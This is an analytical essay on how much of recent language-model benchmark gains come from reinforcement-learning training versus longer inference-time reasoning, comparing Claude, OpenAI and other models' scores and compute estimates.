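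Compute-equivalent gain also may not be a meaningful unit here. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists RL with checkable answers among the changes that "are not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". Using the unit assumes that some larger pretraining run would have produced the same score. Ho and Berg concede that for very large gains such a run may be impossible, because there isn't enough text to train on. The comparison is easier to defend for a tenfold gain.

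The gain of 10 came with a higher cost of using the model. Ho and Berg report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 2 to 3 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even without extended thinking, the mode in which it reasons at length before answering. Extended thinking multiplies this by another 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times. A larger pretraining run would also have made answers more expensive, but by much less. If a developer used ten times the compute to train a model with 3.2 times as many parameters on 3.2 times as much text, each token would cost about 3.2 times as much to generate.

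### Which benchmarks improved

The central estimate of 10 hides large differences between benchmarks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, the compute-equivalent gain on the mock AIME was four times that on GPQA Diamond. The ranking of benchmarks also varied by developer, with the OpenAI models gaining more on the mock AIME than on MATH level 5 and the Claude models showing the reverse.

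Other benchmarks show smaller improvements in points. By Epoch AI's figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 17 points on the general benchmark LiveBench, by 13 on the programming benchmark Aider Polyglot, and by 4 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. (The last gain looks small partly because both models were near the bottom of the scale. The score still doubled, from 4% to 8%.)

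To see how widely reasoning helped, Ho and Berg compared the average scores of reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on each benchmark in Epoch's collection that had scores for such pairs. The reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks, and scored more than 5 percentage points higher on most of the rest.

Scores improved little or not at all on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where someone took a photograph, and Lech Mazur's Writing, which tests creative fiction. OpenAI reportedly found that o1-preview was hardly better than GPT-4o at personal writing and editing. Ho and Berg suggest that tasks without a checkable answer are harder to train models on, and that weak image understanding may hold models back on GeoBench. But neither explanation fits every benchmark. Reasoning models do notably better on VPCT, which also involves images. On AidanBench,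 which tests open-ended creativity, o1 and even the small o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model known for good writing and probably trained with more compute.

Benchmark designers prefer questions with clear answers, which are also the easiest to use in RL, so the 10% describes only Epoch's collection. The share among all the things people use models for could be much higher. Epoch AI's later analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, has the same limitation. It finds faster progress on several measures around the arrival of reasoning models, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

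### Half the gain, or four fifths?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is more useful than o1 for separating the effects of training from those of thinking, because users can switch its extended thinking off. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) confirms that the same model answers in both modes, so any difference between them must come from the extra thinking.

Ho and Berg split the gain between training and extended thinking by comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They calculated one compute-equivalent gain with 3.7 Sonnet's thinking off and three with it on, each at a different thinking budget. They then divided each of the three by the first to get the part that thinking added. The two parts were roughly equal. Because compute-equivalent gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain would mean about 3.2 times from training and another 3.2 times from thinking.

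Toby Ord objected that switching off extended thinking does not bring Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers back to the length of its predecessor's. According to Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*, the benchmark prompt tells every model to solve the problem step by step, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasons in writing in either mode. It also does so at greater length than its predecessor. Stopping a model from reasoning in writing takes more effort than switching off extended thinking. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* needed special prompts for each benchmark and restrictions on the form of the output.

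Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, therefore compared the two Claude models at the same number of tokens. Using Epoch's data, he plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of its average output length, and the points lay close to a straight line. He extended this line back to the length of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers and measured how far the older model's score fell below it. He credits this improvement at equal length to RL, and the rest of the gain, up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's highest score, to longer thinking.

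| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer thinking | Longer thinking's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5 the longest answers had about 30 times as many tokens as those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score at equal length is an uncertain extrapolation, because even its shortest answers were 2 to 3 times as long as its predecessor's. On the mock AIME, the extended line runs close to zero, where it can't stay straight because scores can't go below zero. Ord says an S-shaped curve would be more accurate there, but that with any such curve the gain at equal length is still substantially smaller than the gain from longer thinking.

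### How the same scores give both answers

Ho and Berg compare results with thinking on and off and measure the difference in equivalent compute, while Ord compares results at equal length and measures the difference in points. A rough calculation can separate the effects of these two choices.

On MATH level 5, Ord's line starts at 63%, which is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 57% plus the 6 points gained at equal length. It reaches 91% at 30 times the length, or about 19 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. With thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes about 2.5 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which adds another 7.5 points on this line and brings the score to about 70.5%. Extended thinking then adds only 20.5 points, or 60% of the total 34-point gain. Ord counts the 7.5 points from longer answers with thinking off as longer thinking, but under Ho and Berg's method they count as training.

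Equivalent compute requires one more step. On the simplest S-shaped curve, the logarithm of compute rises in proportion to

ln(score ÷ (100 − score))

This gives 0.28 for a score of 57%, 0.87 for 70.5% and 2.31 for 91%. Extended thinking accounts for 1.44 of the total rise of 2.03, or 71%. Its share is higher than when measured in percentage points because improvements near the top of the scale take more compute. The steepness of the curve affects both parts equally, so doubts about the size of the compute-equivalent gain do not affect the split.

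The next table repeats the calculation for the other benchmarks, with the same token ratios of 2.5 and 30.

| Longer thinking's share of the gain | Equal length, in points (Ord) | Thinking on or off, in points | Thinking on or off, in equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 82% | 60% | 71% |
| GPQA Diamond | 63% | 46% | 51% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 92% | 67% | 52% |
| Average | 79% | 58% | 58% |

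The last two columns are approximate because they rely on Ord's straight line and on average token counts, but they come close to Ho and Berg's even split. Ho and Berg also included smaller thinking budgets, which would lower the share further. On average, nearly all of the disagreement comes from where each side draws the boundary between training and thinking. The choice of unit matters for single benchmarks but has little effect on the average, because it raises the share on MATH level 5 and lowers it on the mock AIME.

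Ord's boundary is better for explaining what makes each answer more expensive, because extra tokens cost the same whether or not Anthropic calls them extended thinking.

How much that cost matters is a separate dispute. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues, against Ord, that a gain should count as inference scaling only if it comes from spending more relative to the cost of a human doing the same task. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for both Claude models, so 10,000 tokens of thinking cost 15 cents. That is far more than a short answer costs, but far less than an hour of a mathematician's time. The comparison weakens Ord's point about the recurring cost of inference for tasks like these, but it doesn't change how many of the 34 points came with longer answers.

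### The missing score

Separating the effect of training from the effect of answer length requires four scores, as does separating the effect of RL from that of the base model. For the Claude pair, three of the four are available on MATH level 5, and one of those three is extrapolated.

| | Short answers, as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's | Answers about 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | missing |
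| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63%, from Ord's line | 91% |

The score for the older model with the long token budget is missing, so we can only trace the rise from 57% to 91% by changing the training first and the token budget second. The order matters, as an invented example shows.

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old training | 40 | 45 |
| New training | 50 | 80 |

The total gain is 40 points. If we count training first, it adds 10 points and longer answers add 30, so training gets 25% of the credit. If we count longer answers first, they add only 5 points and training adds 35, so training gets 87.5%. Both orders are valid, but they give different results because 25 of the 40 points appear only when both changes are present, and we credit those points to whichever change we count second. Averaging the two orders gives training 56%, but this just splits those 25 points equally.

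The actual split for Claude could change just as much. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have scored 60% on MATH level 5 with the long budget, then counting the effect of longer thinking first would attribute 3 points of the gain to it and 31 to training. Longer thinking's share would fall from Ord's 82% to 9%. The two orders would give the same split only if the older model could have reached 85% by thinking longer.

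Researchers at Epoch AI ran something close to the missing test on GPT-4o and o1-preview. The Decoder reports that they had GPT-4o spend large numbers of tokens on GPQA questions, either by revising its answers or by taking a majority vote among many attempts. Accuracy improved only slightly. Even with a million tokens, GPT-4o did not come close to o1-preview, and the researchers extrapolated that it would still be more than 10 points behind with $1,000 of output tokens.

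For the OpenAI pair, however, the missing score is o1-preview's with short answers. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, complained that OpenAI had fixed the amount of thinking and hidden it from developers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* does not supply the score, because it mostly compares GPT-4o with o1 at its maximum thinking setting. So for the OpenAI pair, we can only measure the gain from length first and then the gain from training, which gives training nearly all the credit. For the Claude pair, we can only measure them in the opposite order, which gives thinking most of the credit. Both results would be true of a single model if RL mainly made long reasoning useful.

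Ord sees RL in much the same way. The GPT-4o test supports this view but doesn't prove it, because revising and voting are different from writing one long chain of thought. Some other way of spending the tokens might have brought GPT-4o closer. (Whether RL teaches a model to reason at length or brings out an ability it already had is a further question, which calls for controlled experiments.)

Anthropic did publish one comparison in which both Claude models had short and long budgets, measured in steps instead of thinking tokens. On OSWorld, a benchmark in which models carry out tasks on a virtual computer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet started out somewhat better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and according to Anthropic it also improved faster with more steps. In the video game Pokémon Red, earlier Sonnet models got stuck near the beginning, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three badges over tens of thousands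 of interactions. In both cases a longer budget helped the newer model more, as in the invented example. Computer use and games also depend on training to act over many turns, so the size of the effect may not carry over to mathematics.

### Did each pair share a base model?

All these calculations assume that the two models in each pair share a base model. If they don't, some of the gain credited to reasoning came from pretraining.

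GPT-4o and o1 plausibly share a base model, but this is unconfirmed. Ho and Berg call GPT-4o the "likely predecessor" of o1, and SemiAnalysis claims that the two share a base. Ho and Berg are less confident that o3 does too, since they think OpenAI may have built it on the later GPT-4.1. Even if GPT-4o and o1 share a base, RL may not be the only difference between them. The researchers who gave GPT-4o more tokens noted that better training data could also explain part of o1-preview's lead.

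The Claude pair has a more visible problem, because the two models' training data ends at different dates. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives April 2024 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without distinguishing between its June and October versions, and November 2024 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* confirms that the newer model was trained on public internet data up to November 2024. These dates make it unlikely that the two models had identical pretraining, but they don't show whether Anthropic continued training the old base model on newer text or trained a new one.

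Anthropic's description fits either case. The company calls Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off an "upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet", which Ho and Berg take as support for a shared base. *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, an essay from the time of the release, describes the release as an upgrade to the underlying model plus a new ability to reason at length.

A better base model would affect the two estimates differently. Ho and Berg would be counting its benefit as reasoning training, so both the total gain of 10 and the half credited to training would be too high. In Ord's estimate, the benefit would be part of the gain at equal length, so RL would have contributed less than 6 points on MATH level 5. Ord argues that this would only strengthen his conclusion, which holds if the better base model raised scores equally at every length. If it also helped the model benefit from long reasoning,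 part of the 28 points would be due to pretraining too.

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a base model, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. Ho and Berg left them out partly because DeepSeek had trained V3 on outputs from an earlier version of R1, built on V2.5. Since V3 had already learned something from a reasoning model, the difference between V3 and R1 understates what reasoning training added.

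Anthropic has a better baseline for the Claude comparison. According to its system card, it tested "an early snapshot with minimal finetuning" of Claude 3.7 Sonnet during development, and ran its safety evaluations on each snapshot with thinking on and off where possible. The early snapshot presumably had the same pretraining as the released model, so its scores on the three benchmarks, with short and long token budgets, would come much closer to isolating the effect of RL than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's do.

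## o1, o3 and GPT-5: what more reinforcement learning bought

OpenAI used ten times as much RL for o3 as for o1. The main public evidence of what developers gain from such an increase is three charts from OpenAI. We can't measure that gain by comparing GPT-4o with o1, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 3.7.

### Three charts and their slopes

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts showing the share of AIME problems the model solved with one attempt at each. The score rises with more RL in the first chart and with more compute spent on the test in the second. The compute axes are logarithmic and OpenAI left the numbers off, but Ord could still tell that each axis covers a factor of almost exactly 100. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the paper version of his essay, reproduces a copy of the charts that includes relative compute and confirms the factor.

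The third chart comes from the launch video for o3 in April 2025. It extends the left-hand chart, using another version of AIME, and covers a 1,000-fold range of training for o1 and a further tenfold range for o3. The presenters did not explain the horizontal axis. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that it most likely shows only RL compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still solved about 25% of the problems, which would be very unlikely if that were all its training compute.

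| Chart | What increases | Increase | AIME score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, right | Inference compute | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1, left | RL compute | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o3 | RL compute | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

The RL lines are about half as steep as the inference line on a logarithmic compute axis, so the same gain requires twice as many tenfold increases in RL compute. Raising the score from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much inference compute, or about 10,000 (100²) times as much RL compute.

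Ord's factor of 10,000 is a round number. The climb takes a factor of about 4,300 at 16.5 points per tenfold increase, and about 7,400 at 15.5 points. The S-shaped curve used above for the Claude models gives about 11,000 for the o1 chart and 4,500 for the o3 chart. All four are within a factor of 2.5 of Ord's figure, so the choice of curve is not the weak point in his argument.

### From slopes to an exchange rate

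Ord's first premise is that these slopes are typical. For inference, he points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the mock AIME and several OpenAI models on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Their scores also rise by about 60 points when compute increases 100-fold. For RL, he has only OpenAI's curves, but he argues that other leading developers are probably not getting notably better returns, since their models are roughly as good as OpenAI's.

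From the two slopes he derives an exchange rate between RL and thinking time:

equivalent increase in tokens = (increase in RL compute)^(RL slope ÷ inference slope)

With a slope ratio of one half, the right-hand side is a square root, so ten times as much RL has the same effect as √10, or about 3.2, times as many tokens.

If o3 had ten times as much RL as o1, it should therefore reach any given score with about a third of the tokens. Ord compared the two models' curves on an OpenAI chart and found a gap of about a factor of three. He found the same gap between o3 and GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix bugs in real software.

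The last step of Ord's argument compares RL with pretraining. Two earlier estimates, one of them from research on board games, suggest that matching a 100-fold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times more training compute than the one before. By Ord's ratio of RL to inference, matching 1,000 times more inference compute takes 1,000², or a million, times more RL compute. He calls this an educated guess, and it's the weakest part of the argument because it combines two uncertain ratios, and the one between inference and training predates reasoning models.

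RL was worth scaling at first despite its poor returns. If o1's RL used 1% as much compute as pretraining, the step to o3 added only 9% to total training compute, for a benefit that would otherwise require tripling the tokens in every answer. The tradeoff gets worse as RL compute approaches pretraining compute, which xAI's chart suggested had already happened with Grok 4. In October 2025 Ord expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 from RL scaling that adds little to total compute, and in the paper a month later he allowed for "another jump or two".

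### How typical are the slopes?

The slope per tenfold increase in compute can be calculated without knowing the absolute amounts, because it depends only on ratios, which the labelled version of the o1 charts supplies. Epoch AI notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company counts compute for reasoning training. If OpenAI leaves out a fixed share, such as a constant fraction of discarded rollouts, the slope stays the same. It changes only if the omitted share grows or shrinks during training.

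The inference slope varies by model and benchmark more than a single rule suggests. In Ord's analysis of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, using more than ten times as many tokens added 15 points, at most half the rate on AIME. He acknowledges that some models level off below 80% and that others improve more slowly. So we can't compare an RL slope from one benchmark with an inference slope from another. Only the two o1 charts share a model and a benchmark, and Ord bases his ratio mainly on them.

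The nearly straight line in the right-hand chart also doesn't show by itself that o1 does better than brute force. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that sampling many answers can produce a similar line on a logarithmic axis. OpenAI reported that on the 2024 AIME, o1 scored 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a majority vote among 64, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. That is about 5 or 6 points per tenfold increase in attempts, compared with 30 per tenfold increase in o1's inference compute on the chart. Gains are harder near the top of the scale, but the difference is large enough to suggest that o1 was using its extra compute much better than a vote would.

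The rate at which scores improve with RL compute is harder to estimate outside mathematics. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports ratings on the programming site Codeforces of 808 for GPT-4o, 1,258 for o1-preview, 1,673 for o1 and 2,724 for an early version of o3. On SWE-bench Verified, o1 gained 8.6% over o1-preview, and o3 gained 22.8% over o1. Models with more RL were clearly better at programming, but the paper doesn't plot these scores against RL compute, and o3 also differed from o1 in other ways.

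More basically, the exchange rate applies only to scores that a model can reach with either more RL or more tokens. GPT-4o with a million tokens still fell well short of o1-preview on GPQA, so no number of extra tokens was known to make up for the difference in training. Epoch AI likewise says that some models cannot do many of the longer tasks in METR's tests with any amount of inference compute until they have had more RL. For such tasks, saying that RL is worth three times as many tokens would greatly understate its value.

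### Longer chains inside the training curve

Reasoning models tend to write longer chains of thought as RL training continues. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) tracked this in a model trained on competitive programming. Across checkpoints saved during training, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the average number of reasoning tokens. The paper doesn't claim that this relationship holds outside its own training setup.

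If the same thing happened to o1, the left-hand chart contains some of the gain that the right-hand chart measures. How much depends on how far the answers lengthened, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Suppose that they tripled in length while RL compute grew 100 times. At 30 points per tenfold increase in tokens, tripling the length is worth about 14 points, or 43% of the 33 points on the RL chart. If the answers became ten times as long, the extra length would account for 30 of the 33 points. (This assumes that versions from early in training would have gained as much from extra tokens as the finished o1 did, which is doubtful. They may have had to learn how to use them.)

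Longer rollouts also increase the compute each training step takes, which flattens the curve of score against compute. In DeepSeek's chart for R1-Zero, the average rollout grew fairly steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over roughly 8,000 steps. When length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows roughly with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times the steps. A score that rises by 30 points for every tenfold increase in steps then rises by only 15 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Part of RL's shallow slope may therefore come from rollouts getting longer, which a developer can control to some extent.

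The two effects push Ord's estimate in opposite directions. Gains from longer answers make RL look more effective than it would if answer length were held equal. But rollouts also use more compute as they get longer, which makes RL look less effective than it would if their length stayed constant. Without the length of o1's answers at each point on the chart, nobody outside OpenAI can correct for either effect.

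### Do the later models confirm the rule?

Comparing o1 with o3 avoids the first of these problems, because it measures how many fewer tokens o3 needs for the same score. But Ord used the RL chart to predict a threefold saving, and the answers in that chart may have been getting longer. If they were, RL alone should save less than that, and something else must have contributed to the threefold saving observed.

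Several other changes may have contributed to the improvement. At the launch of o3, OpenAI (2025) said that it had scaled up both training compute and inference-time reasoning by another factor of ten, and that it had used RL to teach the model to use tools. The base model may also have changed. OpenAI's own charts compare o1 and o3 by cost, so a lower price per token would also move the curves apart. Less than three weeks before he published the comparison, Ord had warned that data from released models "will include gains from all other non-RL sources". The match with his prediction is therefore weaker support than it looks, though if other improvements did contribute, RL contributed even less at equal length than he estimated.

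GPT-5 adds no independent support. OpenAI has not disclosed how much RL the model received. Ord writes that a threefold saving would fit "the expected pattern" of GPT-5 having had ten times as much RL as o3, but he inferred the tenfold increase from the rule the comparison is meant to confirm. Had the saving been fivefold, the same reasoning would have given 25 times as much RL. GPT-5 may also have gained from changes in pretraining, and its total training compute is known only from estimates.

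Ten times as much RL, together with whatever else OpenAI changed, let o3 match o1 at about a third of the cost. The comparison is therefore best read as an upper limit on the effect of the extra RL.

### Training curves from 2026

Other developers have since published RL curves, and the straight line has held up well. In April 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reported log-linear growth in the share of training tasks solved on one attempt and the share solved at least once in 16 attempts. Accuracy also rose smoothly on unseen tasks. In June, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) described log-linear improvement over thousands of steps and showed curves for AIME 2025, competitive programming and SWE-bench Verified. Microsoft did not use another company's model as a teacher, and its model had seen no reasoning traces before RL began, so its curves start without the hidden RL that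 models such as Phi-4-reasoning inherited from their teachers.

These curves do not show whether RL's slope is half that of inference. To test this, a developer would have to plot RL compute and inference compute, both in FLOP, for the same model on the same benchmark. Meta measures RL in steps, and the compute per step can change with the length of rollouts.

Muse Spark shows that RL gains can come without longer answers. Meta penalised the model during RL for thinking too long. On AIME, it first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and finally reached higher scores by lengthening its reasoning again. A developer comparing the model before and after the middle phase could credit RL with a large reduction in tokens, while someone comparing the start and end of the run might attribute the improvement to longer thinking.

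*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares two formulas for such curves. One is a straight line in the logarithm of compute. The other is an S-shaped curve:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

Here C is RL compute, R₀ is the score before RL and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. Both formulas fitted the measured part of the curves almost perfectly. For mathematics, they also predicted scores reliably at up to twice the compute used for fitting, but predictions for coding and planning varied more. The factors of 10,000 and one million in Ord's rule are far larger than two. OpenAI's o3 chart covers the range described by the factor of 10,000, but the factor of one million is an extrapolation.

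The S-shaped formula also explains why no single slope fits all models. At its steepest point, the curve rises by about 0.58 × B × (A − R₀) for each tenfold increase in compute, so a method that raises the ceiling, A, also increases the slope, other things being equal. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* finds that the slope varies with model size and the number of pretraining tokens, as one would expect if the value of RL depends on the base model.

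### Epoch's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responded to Ord in February and accepts much of his argument. Where a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, extra inference compute often seems a more efficient way to improve than extra RL, and RL helps largely by making long outputs useful. Harder tasks often need more steps anyway, which add to the cost of every run.

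Its first objection is that the data on RL scaling are thin. Ord estimated his slopes from a few points on charts that originally had no numbers on their axes, and such trends are often sensitive to details that outsiders can't see. Better methods can also change the slope. Epoch points to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, where an improved recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method behind R1. If the RL slope on the o1 chart doubled, it would match the inference slope, and 100 times as much RL compute would produce the gain that takes 10,000 times as much at the original slope. The paper's experiment shows that slopes can change a lot, but it used far less compute than o1 or o3 and doesn't establish that OpenAI's slope changed.

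Epoch also thinks OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient at the time, because RL was a small part of the training bill. Since then, developers have probably found better methods and built better and more varied tasks. They have also put much of their effort into applying RL to new fields, instead of pushing it as far as possible in mathematics and coding. If so, the o1 and o3 curves come from an early period when RL was rather inefficient.

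The second objection is that, even if Ord's numbers are right, the cost of inference is not the lasting burden he takes it to be. Epoch argues that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls very roughly by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Smaller models learn to match larger ones, often by imitating their reasoning. Developers train models to be more concise, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. Software and chips also improve, so each token becomes cheaper to generate. In Epoch's example, a piece of work that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would, at the faster rate, cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

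Epoch's measured example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens are more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months. This is equivalent to a 5.2-fold fall per year, the bottom of Epoch's range.

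Epoch cautions that the decline might slow, since there is probably a size below which a model can't have strong general abilities however it is trained. It also says that models that learn mainly by imitating larger ones seem more brittle and tend to do especially well on benchmarks, so falling benchmark costs may exaggerate the savings on real work.

Ord is concerned with the cost of advancing the frontier, while Epoch measures the cost of matching what earlier models could do, so this reply doesn't really refute him. A company that always wants the best available result pays the cost of advancing the frontier at every release, even if the cost of matching older results falls tenfold a year. Evidence from Redwood Research makes even the frontier cost look less alarming. Frontier models complete tasks at the limit of their ability, where they succeed about half the time, for roughly 3% of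 what a human would cost, and that share has not risen as the tasks have become longer.

### When inference gains become training gains

Falling token counts also affect whether a gain is attributed to training or to inference compute. Suppose a model scores 40 with short answers and 70 with long ones, so 30 points of its score depend on inference compute. If its successor scores 70 with short answers a year later, anyone comparing the two models at that length will attribute the same 30 points to training.

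For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI gave o1 further RL on coding and built a procedure around the resulting model, o1-ioi. The model generated 10,000 solutions to each part of a problem, and the procedure grouped them by how they behaved on test inputs and ranked the groups. On Codeforces, the extra RL raised o1's rating from 1,673 to 1,807. Inference compute and human design added another 407 points through the full procedure, bringing the rating to 2,214. The early version of o3 then reached 2,724 without any such procedure. It had learned during RL to write simple, slow programs and check its faster ones against them.

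The Olympiad results show the same change. o1-ioi scored 213 points with the 50 submissions per problem that human contestants are allowed. A later version of o3 made about 1,000 attempts at each whole problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most compute. It scored 395.64, enough for a gold medal. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports the number of attempts but not of tokens, so o3 may have made up part of the difference in attempts by thinking longer on each one. Even so, RL had replaced much of what the hand-built procedure did.

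Both accounts are correct, but adding them together counts the same gain twice. An analyst who credits inference with 30 points in the first year and training with the same 30 points in the second overstates the total improvement. To avoid this, a two-year comparison has to state how many tokens the older and newer models use. If both use the same number, the whole gain comes from training and other changes to the model, even if models released in between used more. If the newer model uses more, only the part of its score that it would lose at the old token count depends on the extra inference.

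Compute can also move between categories. For example, DeepSeek had one model write the 600,000 solutions on which it trained R1. Writing them took inference compute, but that compute belongs in the total for training R1.

We still can't tell from a saving in tokens which kind of training produced it. On FrontierMath, o4-mini needed 8.6 times as many tokens as GPT-5.2. By Ord's exchange rate, RL would have had to grow 74-fold (8.6²) to produce that saving alone. OpenAI may have increased RL by that much, but a larger base model, better data or more efficient RL could also explain the saving. GPT-5.2's higher price per token is consistent with a larger model, though prices are poor evidence of size. We would need o4-mini's score with 5 million tokens and GPT-5.2's with 43 million even to divide the improvement between training and thinking time.

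## GPT-4.5 and GPT-5: a larger pretraining run against more post-training

In 2025 OpenAI released one model that relied mainly on a larger pretraining run and another that relied mainly on post-training. GPT-4.5, released in February, was the company's largest model so far and answered without a long chain of thought. GPT-5, released in August, scored higher on benchmarks, although it probably took less compute to train. By then OpenAI had stopped supporting GPT-4.5, and some observers concluded that pretraining had stalled.

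Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 is not a controlled test, because GPT-5 came later and can also use more compute when answering. But GPT-4.5's scores are useful on their own, because it is a rare case of a frontier developer greatly increasing pretraining without adding RL for reasoning.

### How much compute each model took

OpenAI gave no FLOP figure for GPT-4.5 at its launch. The nearest thing to one is a sentence in OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), which credits the model with "improving on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than 10x". Read literally, that is a claim about efficiency, but outside analysts generally assume about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. (The same sentence called GPT-4.5 "not a frontier model". Toby Ord drew attention to this, and OpenAI later removed the sentence, according to *On GPT-4.5*.)

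The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, estimates GPT-4's training compute in three ways. Reports of 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as do reports of 25,000 A100 chips running for three months at 33% utilisation. The third estimate starts from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and multiplying that by 100 gives 3 × 10²⁵. tmychow settles on 2.5 × 10²⁵, which puts GPT-4.5 at about ten times that, or 2.5 × 10²⁶. Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI hardware, gets 3 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5 by assuming that OpenAI used 100,000 H100 chips for three months at 40% utilisation.

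For GPT-5, Epoch AI's median estimate is about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice tmychow's figure for GPT-4 and a fifth of the figure for GPT-4.5. Epoch assumed that RL took between 10% and 200% as much compute as pretraining:

total training compute = pretraining compute × (1 + RL share)

GPT-5's total compute is therefore between 1.1 and 3 times its pretraining compute. If the median estimate of the total corresponds to RL using 45% as much compute as pretraining, which is near the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, then pretraining took about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even if RL used twice as much compute as pretraining, the total would be only about 10²⁶ FLOP. To match GPT-4.5's total, RL would have had to use about six times as much compute as pretraining. The ranking of the two models by compute is therefore much more certain than the estimate for either one.

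The claim that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 applies only to the final training runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute once experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### GPT-4.5's scores

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares the model with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model, at its high setting. All figures are percentages.

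| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |
| MMMLU (general knowledge in many languages) | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15 |

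OpenAI counted one attempt per task on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Lancer. It used 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The scores on both benchmarks are OpenAI's best internal results.

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all six benchmarks, by 27 points on AIME and 24 on SimpleQA. Its gain on SWE-bench was small, only 2 to 7 points according to OpenAI's system card. o3-mini did far better than GPT-4.5 in mathematics and bug fixing, but worse than even GPT-4o on freelance programming and factual questions. Comparing GPT-4.5 with reasoning models on AIME alone would therefore miss much of what GPT-4.5 was good at.

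Outside tests also put GPT-4.5 between the older chat models and the reasoning models. Simon Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* gives Aider Polyglot scores of 45% for GPT-4.5, 23.1% for GPT-4o and 60.4% for o3-mini. DeepSeek V3, which used about a seventy-fifth of GPT-4.5's estimated pretraining compute, scored 48%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60% with extended thinking off.

METR measured a time horizon of about 30 minutes for GPT-4.5, meaning that the model completes half of the tasks that take a person that long. This is longer than GPT-4o's time horizon but shorter than those of o1 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR had only a week with an earlier version of the model, and ran it in a harness built for o1.

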